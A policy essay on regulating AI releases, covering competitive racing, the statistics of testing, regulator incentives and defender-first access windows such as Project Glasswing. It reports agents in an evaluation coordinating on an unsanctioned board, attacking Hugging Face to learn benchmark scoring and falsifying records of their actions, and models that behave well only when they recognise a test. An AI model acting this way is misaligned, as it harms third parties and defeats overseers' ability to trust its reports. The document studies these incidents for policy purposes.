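In a made-up example, two firms have very similar systems, which are either both safe or both unsafe, with an 80% chance that they are safe. A test would show which. If the systems are safe, the market will be worth 10 in total. Releasing early costs a firm 2 on average, because its expected liability exceeds its early revenue. If both firms test, they split the market and each expects 0.8 × 5 = 4. But a firm that releases early while the other tests gets 80% of the market and expects 0.8 × 8 − 2 = 4.4. Its rival then expects only 1.6, and would expect 2 by releasing early too. Both firms therefore release early, and each expects 2 instead of the 4 it would expect if both tested. They also expose the public to a possibly unsafe product to learn what a test would have shown.

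In this situation, a regulator that made both firms test would increase their profits as well as protect the public. A firm that complains about the cost of delay fears being delayed while its rival isn't, so its complaint may be true for that firm but not for the industry.

Competition can also make firms too slow. If their technologies are very similar and tests are unreliable, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from its experience. Choi and colleagues find that as the risk rises, firms can go from rushing to waiting for each other, and then to a point where both rightly avoid early release. In some cases, rushing and waiting are both stable, and a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

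When the possible harm to society is large, they generally find it best for neither firm to release early. They suggest adjusting liability, reducing the first-mover advantage and encouraging firms to use less similar technology. But they admit that governments have few ways to change the last two, which is an argument for direct rules on release. Rushing can also make the product more dangerous. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors in which firms race to build human-level AI, and the resources a firm spends on moving faster are not available for making its system safer.

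### When the rival is in another country

A regulator can require every firm in its own country to test, but it usually can't do the same abroad. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Lian and Schaab (2026) show in *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* that strategic interactions between countries shape each country's incentives to regulate.

In the running example, suppose release is irreversible and some people will use an identical foreign system if their own government holds the domestic one back. They pay the foreign developer 10 for something worth 10 to them, so the country gains nothing from their use but still bears the external harm, which averages 9.5. Testing the domestic system is therefore worth 2.25 for each person who waits and −9.5 for each person who switches. Immediate release is worth 0.5 per person, so the country does better by releasing its own system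 immediately if more than about 15% of people would switch.

For the world as a whole, testing remains better as long as anyone waits, because the foreign developer's revenue still benefits someone. But if every government considers only its own country's interests, they may all choose immediate release, as the two firms did. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to test or by blocking the foreign system during the test. Blocking may be feasible for a paid service, but it is nearly impossible for weights that anyone can download.

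Military rivalry adds to the pressure to deploy early. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes Geist and Lohn's warning that the riskiest periods come immediately after AI makes something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. A state that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy its system during that period.

Governments may overestimate what they lose by waiting. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition is unlike a race because it has no finish line. It adds that competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer new systems, so a country that rushes ahead often speeds up its rivals too. If that is right, releasing a system early gives a country a shorter lead than supporters of early release expect, so it loses less by waiting.

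China offers some evidence that regulation and rapid progress can coexist. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Chinese government began regulating AI seriously in 2021, and that its most important measure, in 2023, covered generative AI used by the public. Carnegie doesn't credit regulation for China's gains on the United States, but concludes that competition and regulation are compatible. This evidence is limited because the 2023 rules mainly aimed to stop models from producing content that breaks China's information controls. Developers can check for forbidden content fairly quickly, whereas testing for slow or rare harms could take up much of a model's useful life.

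## What a test can and cannot reveal

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a test either improves everyone's estimates of a system's harm or leaves them unchanged, so it never misleads anyone. A real test, however, can miss harm. The harm may be too rare to appear among a few thousand users, or it may appear only at scale or after long use. The test users may also differ from the public, or the system may behave differently during testing. A larger test helps detect rare harms, but it helps little if the test users are unrepresentative and may barely help if the system behaves well only during tests.

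### How rare harms slip through

Suppose each use of a system has the same small probability p of causing a harmful event, independently of every other use. The chance of n uses without an event is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before such a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper bound on the rate of harm, with 95% confidence, after n clean uses.

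After 10,000 clean uses, the upper bound on the event rate is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 events in a billion uses. The true number may be zero, but a system that would cause 50,000 events in a billion uses would pass this test 61% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1,000 events in a billion uses takes 3 million clean uses, and lowering it to one event takes 3 billion, three times as many uses as the release itself. Whether this matters depends on the event. A chatbot that gave 300,000 wrong answers about tax in a billion would be doing very well, but 300,000 conversations that led someone to self-harm would be a disaster.

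A clean test may therefore barely lower a regulator's estimate of the risk. In the earlier worked example, the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is seriously harmful, and should release it to everyone if that chance falls below one in nine. Suppose a harmful system would show signs of harm once in 100,000 uses on average. After 10,000 clean uses, the regulator's estimate falls only to 18.4%. The estimate reaches one in nine after about 69,000 clean uses, and 1.2% after 300,000.

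These figures are optimistic if the uses are not independent. If 100 people use a system 100 times each, and the harm depends mainly on who is using it, the regulator has roughly 100 independent observations rather than 10,000, so the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

### Scale, long use and different users

Independence also fails when copies of a system influence one another. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research conducted the investigation jointly.

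One agent started the main board, and more than 50 were using it within a few hours. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Testing one agent alone would not have shown any of this, no matter how many times the test was run.

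The length of the test also mattered. More than two days after the main board started, large numbers of agents began attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An evaluation that ended after one day would have revealed cheating and unauthorised messages but not the attack.

Longer use inside a company, which resembles a beta test with employees as the users, can reveal some of these problems before release. In 2026 OpenAI reported that a model it was using internally for long tasks had taken misaligned actions, meaning actions its staff didn't want. It then replayed a small set of these cases with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the actions, and it judged the ones still missed to be of low severity. But the replay covered only known cases of misbehaviour, so it is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch new kinds. Internal use is also a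 limited test because employees aren't representative of the public.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) divides users into the naive, the well-behaved and the nefarious. Naive users may misuse a product by accident or let criminals take over their accounts. Nefarious users look for ways to exploit the product. A developer choosing test users will probably end up with too many well-behaved ones.

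Suppose one person in 1,000 would try to misuse a system. A release to 100 million people would then reach 100,000 such people. A random test group of 10,000 would include about ten of them, but a vetted group of the same size might include only one. If that person does no harm, the 95% upper bound on the share of malicious users who would succeed is 95%, so as many as 95,000 could succeed after release. Applying the 3/n rule to all 10,000 test users would put that bound too low, at 30,000.

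Test conditions can also make a system look more dangerous than it would be in public use. About 5% of the agents involved in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but OpenAI had deliberately switched off its cybersecurity filters. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they didn't test this. The rest of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

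### Systems that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as one reason why examining a finished model is not enough. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

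This behaviour can make even a large test misleading. Suppose a model would misbehave in one of every 1,000 ordinary uses, but recognises 99% of test uses and behaves well in them. Of 10,000 test uses, only 100 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The chance of finding no misbehaviour is about 90%, compared with about 1 in 22,000 if the model treated every test as real. A regulator that applied the 3/n rule to all 10,000 uses would set the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour at less than a third of the true rate.

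Beta tests have an advantage over artificial evaluations because the users are doing real work, which gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The advantage is smaller if the model can detect that a trial is monitored unusually closely. A regulator could compare the model's behaviour under heavy and light monitoring, but lighter monitoring makes it easier to miss harm.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

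A regulator using an imperfect test has to decide how bad a result must be before it refuses release. If it sets a stricter standard, it will approve fewer harmful systems but refuse more harmless ones, and it can reduce both errors only with better evidence.

Kaivanto works out the best standard with signal detection theory, a statistical method for making decisions from noisy evidence. Each system gets a risk score. Harmful systems score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of harmless systems. The quality of the test, d′, is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group. If d′ is 2, a harmful system scores higher than a harmless one 92% of the time. If d′ is 0.5, it does so only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

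The regulator should refuse release when a score is more than R times as likely to come from a harmful system as from a harmless one, where

R = (chance harmless × cost of wrongful refusal) / (chance harmful × cost of wrongful approval).

If harmless systems score zero on average and both groups have a spread of one, this means refusing any system that scores above

x* = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′.

In the worked example, there is an 80% chance that the system is harmless enough to be worth 5 per user to society, so society loses 5 if the regulator wrongly refuses it. There is a 20% chance that the system does 50 of harm and 10 of benefit, so society loses 40 if the regulator wrongly approves it. R is then (0.8 × 5)/(0.2 × 40) = 0.5, which means the regulator should refuse even when the score is somewhat more likely to have come from a harmless system. If the harm were 20 instead of 50, society would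 lose only 10 from a wrongful approval, and R would be 2. The regulator would then need fairly strong evidence of danger before refusing.

| Quality of test (d′) | Harm in the bad case | Harmless systems refused | Harmful systems approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 20 | 9% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 87% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5% | 87% |

With the weak test, the regulator mostly does what it would have done without a test. When the harm in the bad case is 50, the weak test improves the expected outcome by only about 0.1 per user, compared with about 2.3 for the better test and 4 for a perfect one. These values exclude the cost of the test, so a test this noisy might not be worth running even if it is fairly cheap.

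Kaivanto sorts the possible decisions into red, green and amber. A decision is red when the best threshold is so low that practically any test result leads to refusal, and green when it is so high that practically any result leads to approval. Between them are amber, or "wait-and-monitor", decisions, where the result could lead to either. If the test is worthless, there is no amber range, and the regulator should refuse when R is below 1 and approve when it is above. Kaivanto uses this to explain why the debate becomes polarised when people stop trusting scientists. Each group then disregards the evidence and acts on its own view of which mistake would be worse.

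The red decision corresponds to a weak precautionary principle, under which governments may act against serious threats before the science is certain. The green decision corresponds to a weak "innovation principle", which takes into account the benefits lost when useful technology is blocked. Kaivanto argues that a regulator can hold both principles consistently because it weighs the same two errors in either case. This seems right, although people can still disagree about every number in the formula, as Kaivanto admits.

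The amber decision is less well founded, because the formula compares only approval with refusal and gives one or the other for any score. Kaivanto counts the option value of better evidence as part of the loss from a wrongful approval, but does not work out how long a regulator should wait. Kaivanto argues that a sandbox keeps a decision in the amber range by limiting the scale of deployment. In the worked example, however, a cap on users reduces the losses from both errors in the same proportion, so R stays at 0.5. A cap changes R only if it reduces one loss proportionally more than the other, for instance because a small release is easier to reverse.

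Kaivanto also thinks that sandboxes suit particular applications better than general-purpose models. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a tool that reads medical scans, but a model that writes, codes and makes telephone calls has too many uses to list, so nobody can estimate how much harm each mistake would do. This is a good reason to distrust a precise threshold for such a model, but the regulator still has to decide whether to allow its release.

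### Why regulators judged in hindsight are slow

Regulators may also limit releases for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose critics will eventually discover how good a product was and blame the regulator according to the size of its mistake. The regulator has no probabilities for the possible outcomes, so it tries to keep the worst possible criticism as mild as it can.

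If the product might turn out either better or worse than the status quo, the best level of approval, from 0 for a ban to 1 for full release, is

y = (m − v₀)/(m − l).

Here v₀ is the value of the status quo, m the best possible value of the product and l the worst. In the worked example, these are 0, 5 and −40, so y is 5/45, or one-ninth. Critics can blame the regulator for about 4.4 per member of the population whether the system proves harmful (40 × 1/9 in harm) or harmless (5 × 8/9 in lost benefits).

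The regulator would choose this level whether the chance of serious harm was 1% or 50%, and even if the limited release taught it nothing. In Malladi's model, the truth about the product becomes known anyway, perhaps because another country approves it. The level y can represent a delay instead of a share of the market, which may explain why some regulators take so long.

Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist, whose team was ready to recommend a new type of insulin after four months. A supervisor objected that if anything went wrong, "people will say we rushed it, and we'll be toast". Malladi also notes that FDA reviews have taken from a week to 82 months after companies submitted all their evidence, although the agency approves almost every drug that gets that far. Fear of criticism is a plausible reason for at least some of the delay, but one anecdote and a wide range of review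 times don't prove it, since some applications are harder to assess than others.

To an outsider, this kind of limited release looks just like a beta test. The easiest way to tell them apart is to check whether the regulator announced beforehand what it would measure and which results would lead to wider release. A regulator that didn't may be limiting the release to protect itself rather than to learn.

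### When the test does the damage

Guerreiro and colleagues measure a test's harm by the number of people who use the system. OpenAI's July evaluation had no public users, yet it harmed another company, Hugging Face. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack on the company. They reached private database records and repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

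The agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures whether AI can exploit known weaknesses in software. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored, and less to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small, successful falsifications. The agents expected an automated check of how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not set one up.

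The test's design contributed to this behaviour. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents given these tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI also launched very large numbers of agents at once and let many of them run for days.

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. Agents gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, made changes and approved a restart on 7 July, four days before the attack escalated.

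Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which a model under development hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A regulator that requires more tests should therefore also set rules for running them safely, especially when they are meant to find out how dangerous a system can be.

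OpenAI later held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it did smaller tests. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* lists OpenAI's other changes, including stronger isolation for code that models write, blocked internet access, continuous security testing and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. In November OpenAI said that its frontier training was running without live internet access. These precautions are sensible, but they make the tests less realistic. An evaluation without internet access can't show everything a model would do once it had access.

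Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the July incident, because it happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for instance on whether monitoring covers every place the model is running. A regulator that examines only the product awaiting release may miss both kinds of problem.

### Who sees the results

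Even a good test is of little use to a regulator that sees only the favourable results. In the full version of Malladi's model, a firm can't invent successful trials but can hide failed ones. Suppose a test catches a harmful system 70% of the time. A developer that runs five independent tests on such a system has an 83% chance of getting at least one clean result, which it could then report alone. A regulator should therefore require developers to register tests in advance and report every result, or place its own staff where they can observe the testing.

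In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and publish its own risk assessments. The team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but it can remove confidential information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

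In its first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on them, so readers know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning.

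OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each has a defined scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, evaluation and internal use. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect behaviour such as deception.

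OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly stronger on access, though the difference is smaller on publication because both companies can remove confidential evidence. OpenAI's programme has the advantage of using four organisations with different methods, which are less likely to all miss the same problem.

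All these evaluators still depend on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about this in their report on the July attack. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They acknowledged that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

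OpenAI also agreed the questions with the investigators and set the dates they could examine. They could not investigate whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. They had six days on site and too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. They noticed errors in its work but no deliberate deception, though they admitted they might have missed it.

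A regulator with legal powers could demand the missing records and choose its own questions. It would also have a strong case for seeing the evidence that companies redact from public reports. Publishing that evidence could reveal commercial secrets to rivals, but an official who has to decide whether a system is safe to release could review it and would be bound to keep it confidential.

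## Releasing to selected users first

A limited release can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it. Suppose an AI model is very good at finding security flaws in software. If criminals and software companies get the model on the same day, the criminals can attack flaws that the companies haven't had time to repair. The developer can instead start with a defender-first window, a period in which selected organisations use the model to repair flaws before the public gets it.

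Unlike a beta test, which improves the regulator's estimate of the harm, a defender-first window reduces the harm itself. In the earlier worked example, the benefit b is 10 per user and the expected external harm h is 14, because there is a 20% chance that the harm is 50 per user instead of 5. If repairs during the window cut the serious harm from 50 to 30, h falls to 10, which equals b, so the regulator can release the system to everyone even if it has learned nothing new about the system.

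Testing and repairs also call for different users. A good test group resembles the public, including its careless and malicious members. For repairs, the developer needs the people who maintain the most important software, and should keep malicious people out.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic was worried enough to first spend 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, a check it had never done before. Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

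The biggest change was in building exploits, the programs or inputs that turn a flaw into an attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had since patched. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a remote computer, and had a complete exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, names this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

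Outside groups mostly agreed that Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were a real advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence, including about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, and found a major advance in exploiting security flaws.

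On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

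Anthropic said that its decision to limit the release did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, and it still judged catastrophic risks to be low. A regulator that relied only on thresholds like those in the policy would have had no reason to ask for a limited release.

### What the partners found and what got fixed

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that searched OpenBSD cost under $20,000, according to Carlini and colleagues. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

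Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, which gives the first overall results, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of the total, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

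Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in more than 1,000 open-source software projects, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these flaws and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic said the patch count was low partly because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also admitted that it was adding to the load on already overwhelmed maintainers, and some had asked it to slow down. Companies moved faster when they could repair their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

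Anthropic's public dashboard counts flaws of every severity. In May, it listed 1,596 reported flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

### The June release

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards a general release would need.

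A week later, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough. On 9 June, 63 days after the launch of Glasswing, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen the model's conversations. If a request seems to concern cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. They returned on 1 July.

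Testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. This was fairly good evidence for releasing the model, but such a complete change in Anthropic's public position in seven days is uncomfortable. When the window ended depended on Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards.

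Anthropic kept the split between two versions for its 5.1 models, giving the public Fable 5.1 and vetted users Mythos 5.1. In October it moved Glasswing members into a wider programme with three levels of access.

### Was Glasswing a beta test?

Guerreiro and colleagues describe Glasswing as a restricted release "designed to generate information about potential risks before wider deployment", and say it is exactly the kind of beta test their theory predicts. Anthropic described the purpose differently. *Claude Project Glasswing* describes giving defenders "a head start", and Carlini and colleagues say the aim was to begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

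Some evidence supports the economists' reading. Anthropic said that its findings about Mythos Preview would inform later releases and their safeguards, and it promised to report publicly on what it learned from the project. It learned useful things, above all that repairing flaws had become much harder than finding them.

But the Mythos Preview release lacked the main parts of a beta test. Under the two-stage policy, the test result determines whether the public gets the system, but Anthropic had already said it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It was waiting for better safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous Opus model. The partners were also a poor sample, because vetted security teams working under restrictive terms can't show how fraudsters would use a model or how ordinary people would come to depend on it.

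The six weeks of internal use before the launch look more like a beta test than Glasswing does. Staff used early versions for real work and found rare but reckless actions by the model, as well as problems in the company's own safety procedures. Glasswing is better described as a period of early access for defenders that incidentally produced some information. It is therefore weak evidence that developers will volunteer for tests of the harm their systems do to society.

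### How long the window should last

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to work out how long defenders should have a new model before everyone else gets it. In their game, an AI laboratory announces the length of this head start in weeks. It can also release the model to everyone at once or to no one.

A defender and an attacker race over the same software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then use it every week until everyone has installed the patch. The attacker can also wait for the patch and study it to learn what it fixes.

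Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the player's AI model. With Mythos Preview, the attacker has a 31% chance of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. On average, the two steps take 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The table applies the same arithmetic to a single flaw and excludes attacks developed by studying patches.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Average time to ship a patch | Average time to build an exploit |
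|---|---|---|
| Neither side (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker's average lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. When only the defender has it, the defender is about one and a half weeks ahead. That lead doesn't prevent all the damage, because users still have to install the patch.

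The laboratory chooses the window that maximises

defenders' welfare − (weekly cost of delay × number of weeks withheld).

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to repair, the best early-access window for defenders is 24 weeks. It reduces the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. Landolt and colleagues then used a version with one flaw and varied the success rates at random for four successive upgrades. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80–95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade, and in 95% for Mythos Preview. The best length of the window was much less stable. With one flaw, its median for Mythos Preview was only 12 weeks.

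The success rates are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of language models to produce them from benchmark results and other evidence. The panel had five members, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, but all five were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing different roles, so they may well share the same mistakes. The 80–95% figure reflects how much these five personas disagreed, not the probability that early access is the right policy.

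The cost of delay is also a guess. The researchers looked for a range of costs in which a limited window would be best, and chose a value from it. They set the cost of each week's delay at 5% of the damage from a week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw. At that rate, the 24-week window costs 1.2 units and improves defenders' welfare by 3.48 units. If delay cost three times as much, a window that long would do more harm than good, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile. For Mythos Preview, early access remained the best choice at every cost they examined. But they modeled the laboratory's own cost, which may leave out much of what the public loses by waiting.

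### When attackers can get a substitute

The attacker in this game never gets the new model before the window closes. Commey drops that assumption, because capable attackers may steal the model or find a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders can. Restricting access reduces the danger from such attackers only if it delays them.

In Commey's main example, skilled attackers take about 13 months on average to obtain a substitute for the restricted model (a rate of 0.95 a year), and ordinary defenders take about 17 (0.70 a year). After a year of restriction, there is a 61% chance that the attackers have a substitute and a 50% chance that the defenders do. Immediate release would therefore increase the defenders' chances more than the attackers'. But casual criminals have few ways to get a substitute, so they would gain almost the full capability from a public release.

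A defender-first window gives a useful head start only if the selected defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

[μ/(μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)].

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first bracketed expression is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the window never closes. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

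If μ is 2 (so defenders take six months on average), λ is 0.95 and the window lasts half a year, the defenders' chance of a head start is 0.678 × 0.771, or about 52%. The attackers have a 25% chance of finishing first, and there is a 23% chance that neither side has finished when the public gets the model.

| Defenders' rate μ | Attackers' rate λ | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
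| 2 | 0.95 | 63 days | 27% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 6 months | 52% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 year | 64% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 6 months | 74% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |

Doubling the window raises the chance from 52% to 64%, but doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 74%. Even an endless window wouldn't raise it above 68% without faster deployment. So a developer that can't hold its model back for long can still do a lot of good by helping people install repairs. These rates, like the calibration for Mythos Preview, are illustrative, not measured.

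The 24-week window looks less valuable if attackers can obtain a substitute, as they can in Commey's model. At a rate of 0.95, they would have a 35% chance of doing so before the window ended, which would remove some of the calculated benefit. However, Commey treats deployment as a single event, while Landolt and colleagues model the slow spread of patches and allow attackers to learn from the patches.

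Both models take the AI system's abilities as known and include no learning about it, and the public release goes ahead on schedule whatever happens in the meantime. Real schedules could be more flexible. Commey suggests tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, which seems more sensible than fixing a date before anyone knows how long repairs will take.

### Unequal access, leaks and slow repairs

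Fewer than 60 organisations got Mythos Preview at first, and roughly 200 had access after the June expansion. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools of this kind. Organisations without access can still benefit, because one supplier's patch can protect all its customers. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital with its own ageing software gets little help if it doesn't have access and no supplier maintains the software.

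The general release didn't fully solve this problem. Fable 5's safeguards cover a broad range of offensive techniques, some of which defenders also use to test their own systems, so an outside security team may still need special permission. The developer decides who gets it, and Commey points out that controlled access also protects a developer's revenue. A company might release a model too early or restrict it for longer than the public interest requires.

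Admitting more partners makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in during the window. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 22%, and with 200 it is 63%. Because partners use Mythos Preview on hosted services, Anthropic can shut down a stolen account, but it can't take back any flaws the thief has already found. The lists of unpatched flaws are also valuable to criminals. Neither window model includes leaks from the selected defenders.

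Attackers can also learn about flaws by studying the patches that fix them. In the two-flaw version of Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker relied on this method up to 54% of the time when users were slow to install patches. A defender-first programme can therefore help attackers find flaws in the systems of people who don't update their software.

The low number of fixes in the Glasswing figures is a more basic problem. A flaw that a defender has found but not repaired is as dangerous as before. Extending the window gives maintainers more time, but an unpaid volunteer with hundreds of reports may need money and colleagues more than another three months. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that verifies and prioritises flaws found with AI and passes them to defenders. According to Commey, the announcement included no results on how quickly anyone repaired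 the flaws.

While only selected users have access to a model, everyone else has to do without its other abilities too. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking skills, but it was a general-purpose model. The payments company Stripe later used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which Anthropic says would have taken a team more than two months. Releasing the model with its hacking skills blocked was a good way to end the wait for its other abilities, although the safeguards initially diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

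### How open weights change the choice

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can give the public one version and vetted defenders another, and can tighten the safeguards later. It loses this control if it publishes the weights when early access ends, because skilled attackers can strip the safeguards from their own copies and keep the full model permanently. A developer considering publishing the weights therefore has a stronger reason to wait until defenders have made repairs, or never to publish them.

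Safeguards on published weights can still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Commey compares four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release of weights with safeguards was best in 44% of combinations, a defender-first window followed by open weights with safeguards in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and immediate release with minimal restrictions in 7%.

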